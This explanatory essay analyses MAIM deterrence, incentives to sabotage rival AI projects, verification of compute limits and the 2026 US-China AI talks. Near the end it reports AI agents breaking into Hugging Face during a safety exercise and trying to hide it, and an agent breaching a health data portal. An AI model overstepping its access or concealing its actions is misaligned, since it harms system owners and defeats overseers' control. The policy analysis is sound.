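Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that improving it would slow the companies down. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if the rival presses on, because it has to spend resources on protection and reveals its intentions by doing so. These are reasonable points, but they change the purpose of the threat. If sabotage only makes a project slower and more expensive, it has much the same effect as a chip control, and the rival never agrees to stop.

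MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) has been compared to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is fair but not encouraging. Iran responded to the bombing by shutting inspectors out of the damaged sites, and the inspectors still can't locate its highly enriched uranium. An attack on an AI project could likewise end whatever access outsiders had.

### The temptation to strike early

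In a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too soon. Suppose its leaders rate the harm to them from a rival's breakthrough at 1,000, and the harm from an attack that would prevent it at 50. They would favour attacking once they saw more than a 5% chance that the rival was about to succeed. If they attacked at that threshold and their estimate was right, 19 out of 20 attacks would hit a project that was not about to succeed. Leaders who feared superintelligence more would attack on even less evidence.

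Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that a known ladder of responses would reduce it. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. But preparing for sabotage also gives governments more ways to act on their fears, so the ladder, which no two governments have tried, would have to reassure them more than the preparations alarm them.

An attack could also lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, under which the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as their example of a vague red line that works. If the threat works, it may also protect large American data centres and their power stations, which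 would make China's threat under MAIM less believable.

MAIM's two defenders say it doesn't depend on retaliation, or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. Secrecy might make an attack less likely to escalate, but it makes coercion harder, because the victim doesn't know whose demand to meet or whether the attacks would end if it complied.

Rehman and his co-authors also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence is the real aggression, and that opinion will shift as officials grasp the danger. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, for now, most people regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. A government that struck first would struggle to win support abroad.

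### When would a state rather stop?

The RAND authors raise a more basic problem. A state that stops loses its project, which is also what it loses if a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue and hope. One inequality, a simplification that comes from none of these authors, shows what would have to change. A state does better to stop if

**s × V − C < R − r × V**

V is the value of crossing the threshold first, s is the chance that the project survives sabotage, C is the cost of continuing, and R is any reward for stopping. The added chance that the rival crosses first because this state stopped is r. For simplicity, coming second has a value of −V. The numbers in the table are invented, and C is 10 throughout.

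| Situation | V | s | R | r | Value of racing | Value of stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage works half the time | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | Race |
| Sabotage nearly always works | 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | Stop |
| The same, but the rival may cheat | 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | −5 | −20 | Race |
| Smaller prize, a reward and some checks | 30 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 7 | Stop |

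Without a reward, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to stop a project worth 100, and more than 99% to stop one worth 1,000. This is a problem for MAIM because the belief that superintelligence would bring decisive power makes a government willing to risk war over the threshold, but also makes its rival unwilling to stop.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader in AI would gain so large an advantage. They argue that AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, that a rival could steal the leading model, and that nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Nobody can settle this in advance, so whether threats work depends heavily on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

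Fear of losing control lowers V for both sides, because a state gains nothing from a superintelligence it can't direct. In November 2026 Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans staying in control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He was leading Meta's AI work at the time, so a person can evidently have this fear and still keep building AI.

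If crossing the threshold does not look decisive, a demand to stop short of it is easier for a rival to accept than a demand to reverse. Companies keep their present models, chips and customers, so fewer people at home have a reason to resist. Leaders lose less face, because they can present the limit as their own safety policy. They can also resume work if the other side cheats, which makes the bargain less frightening than one that requires them to destroy something.

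A limit can also bind both countries. China is unlikely to agree to stop while American companies continue, since that would leave it permanently in second place. But a shared limit would appeal less to the United States, which would reach it first and then lose its lead as China caught up. Wildeford and Delaney note that Washington may not want to give up its chance of dominance. The United States may therefore be harder to persuade than China.

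### What could inspectors check today?

Outsiders can find large data centres in satellite images. If inspectors can also count the chips, they can work out the largest training run a country could carry out. At the rate in the first section's example, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 79,000 chips running for a full year.

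Nobody has a good count of China's chips. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 16 clusters of 79,000 each. A limit on declared data centres would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on all the chips a country owns.

Timing a chip's replies could also help to show where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a coded message and the chip's reply take no more than five milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the sender. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it would not show who is using the chip or what it is calculating.

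To check the calculations themselves, inspectors would need help from the developer or the chip. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, examining 300 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. But this works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, and today's chips don't save such snapshots as standard.

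Even good checks on training could miss automated AI research, which may consist of many small experiments and heavy use of already trained models. To detect it, inspectors would have to look at what AI systems are doing inside a company, which would also expose trade secrets and perhaps military secrets.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe this problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of why states can limit some technologies by treaty and not others. An agreement needs enough access to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes a country's other secrets. This is difficult when military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. It is also difficult when the technology is used throughout the army and the economy, because close inspection then exposes more secrets. Battleships are easy to tell apart from cargo ships, so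 inspectors can count them from a distance. AI presents both difficulties, since the same model can write advertisements or plan attacks, and the same data centre can serve businesses and the military.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect code and commands on site and report only whether the developer had kept to the limits. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI and the computer it ran on, which might take as much negotiation as the limit itself.

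### Approaches that rely less on threats

A state can try to survive a rival's breakthrough instead of preventing it. In nuclear strategy, a country that can survive a first strike and still retaliate does not need to fire early. Similarly, if China were confident that American AI could not find its submarines or disable its missile forces, it would have less reason to attack an American data centre. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would help in the same way. Such protections lower V, the value of crossing the threshold first, for both sides and require no inspections. But they do little about an AI that escapes its developer's control, and nobody can be sure which weapons a superintelligence might invent.

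Protecting nuclear forces is different from fortifying the AI project itself, which MAIM's inventors regard as provocative. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. Under this strategy, the United States could still win, but China would have less information and more reason to assume the worst.

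Another approach is to make restraint more attractive. Mazarr argued in *Understanding Deterrence* (2018) that a state's motives matter as much as the threats against it. Some states act aggressively because they feel insecure and see no better choice, so a deterrent policy should also ease their fears. For AI, this favours limits that both countries accept and a share of the benefits for a country that holds back. MIRI also recommends studying inducements and assurances alongside threats. In the table's last row, a reward of 10 and a low risk of cheating made stopping worthwhile, even though sabotage worked only half the time.

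The United States and China agreed on one restraint of this kind in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want, so the promise was easy to make and is only limited evidence about harder ones.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". By then, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared hackers would exploit it.

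The first round took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their texts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The news site Arab48 (2026) noted that the American document did not say who would run the channel or which incidents would count.

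Recent accidents made the need for a US-China AI incident channel clearer. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo names unauthorised access by an AI agent as a likely reason to use the channel.

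The talks seem to have begun with a shared fear of hackers and terrorists, since the leaders agreed to them two months before the Hugging Face attack. The incidents then probably gave the talks a more specific purpose. American pressure may have made China readier to talk in general, and the trade negotiations provided a place to do it, but nothing public shows that either government used a threat to start the talks. The November rule on rented chips did not end them. Three days after Washington announced the rule, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

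So far the talks have produced little that limits anyone. VOA reports that the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions appears in no written statement from the summit. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

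Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected both governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The two sides scheduled the next round for 27 November (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026)). Shared tests would help with any later limit on capability, because both governments would at least measure the same thing.

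The incident channel also needs a threshold for which incidents to share. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents at home, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Agreeing on what to share is much easier than agreeing to stop a training run. The channel could still make war less likely, because a government that quickly learns an attack came from a runaway agent has less reason to treat it as sabotage.
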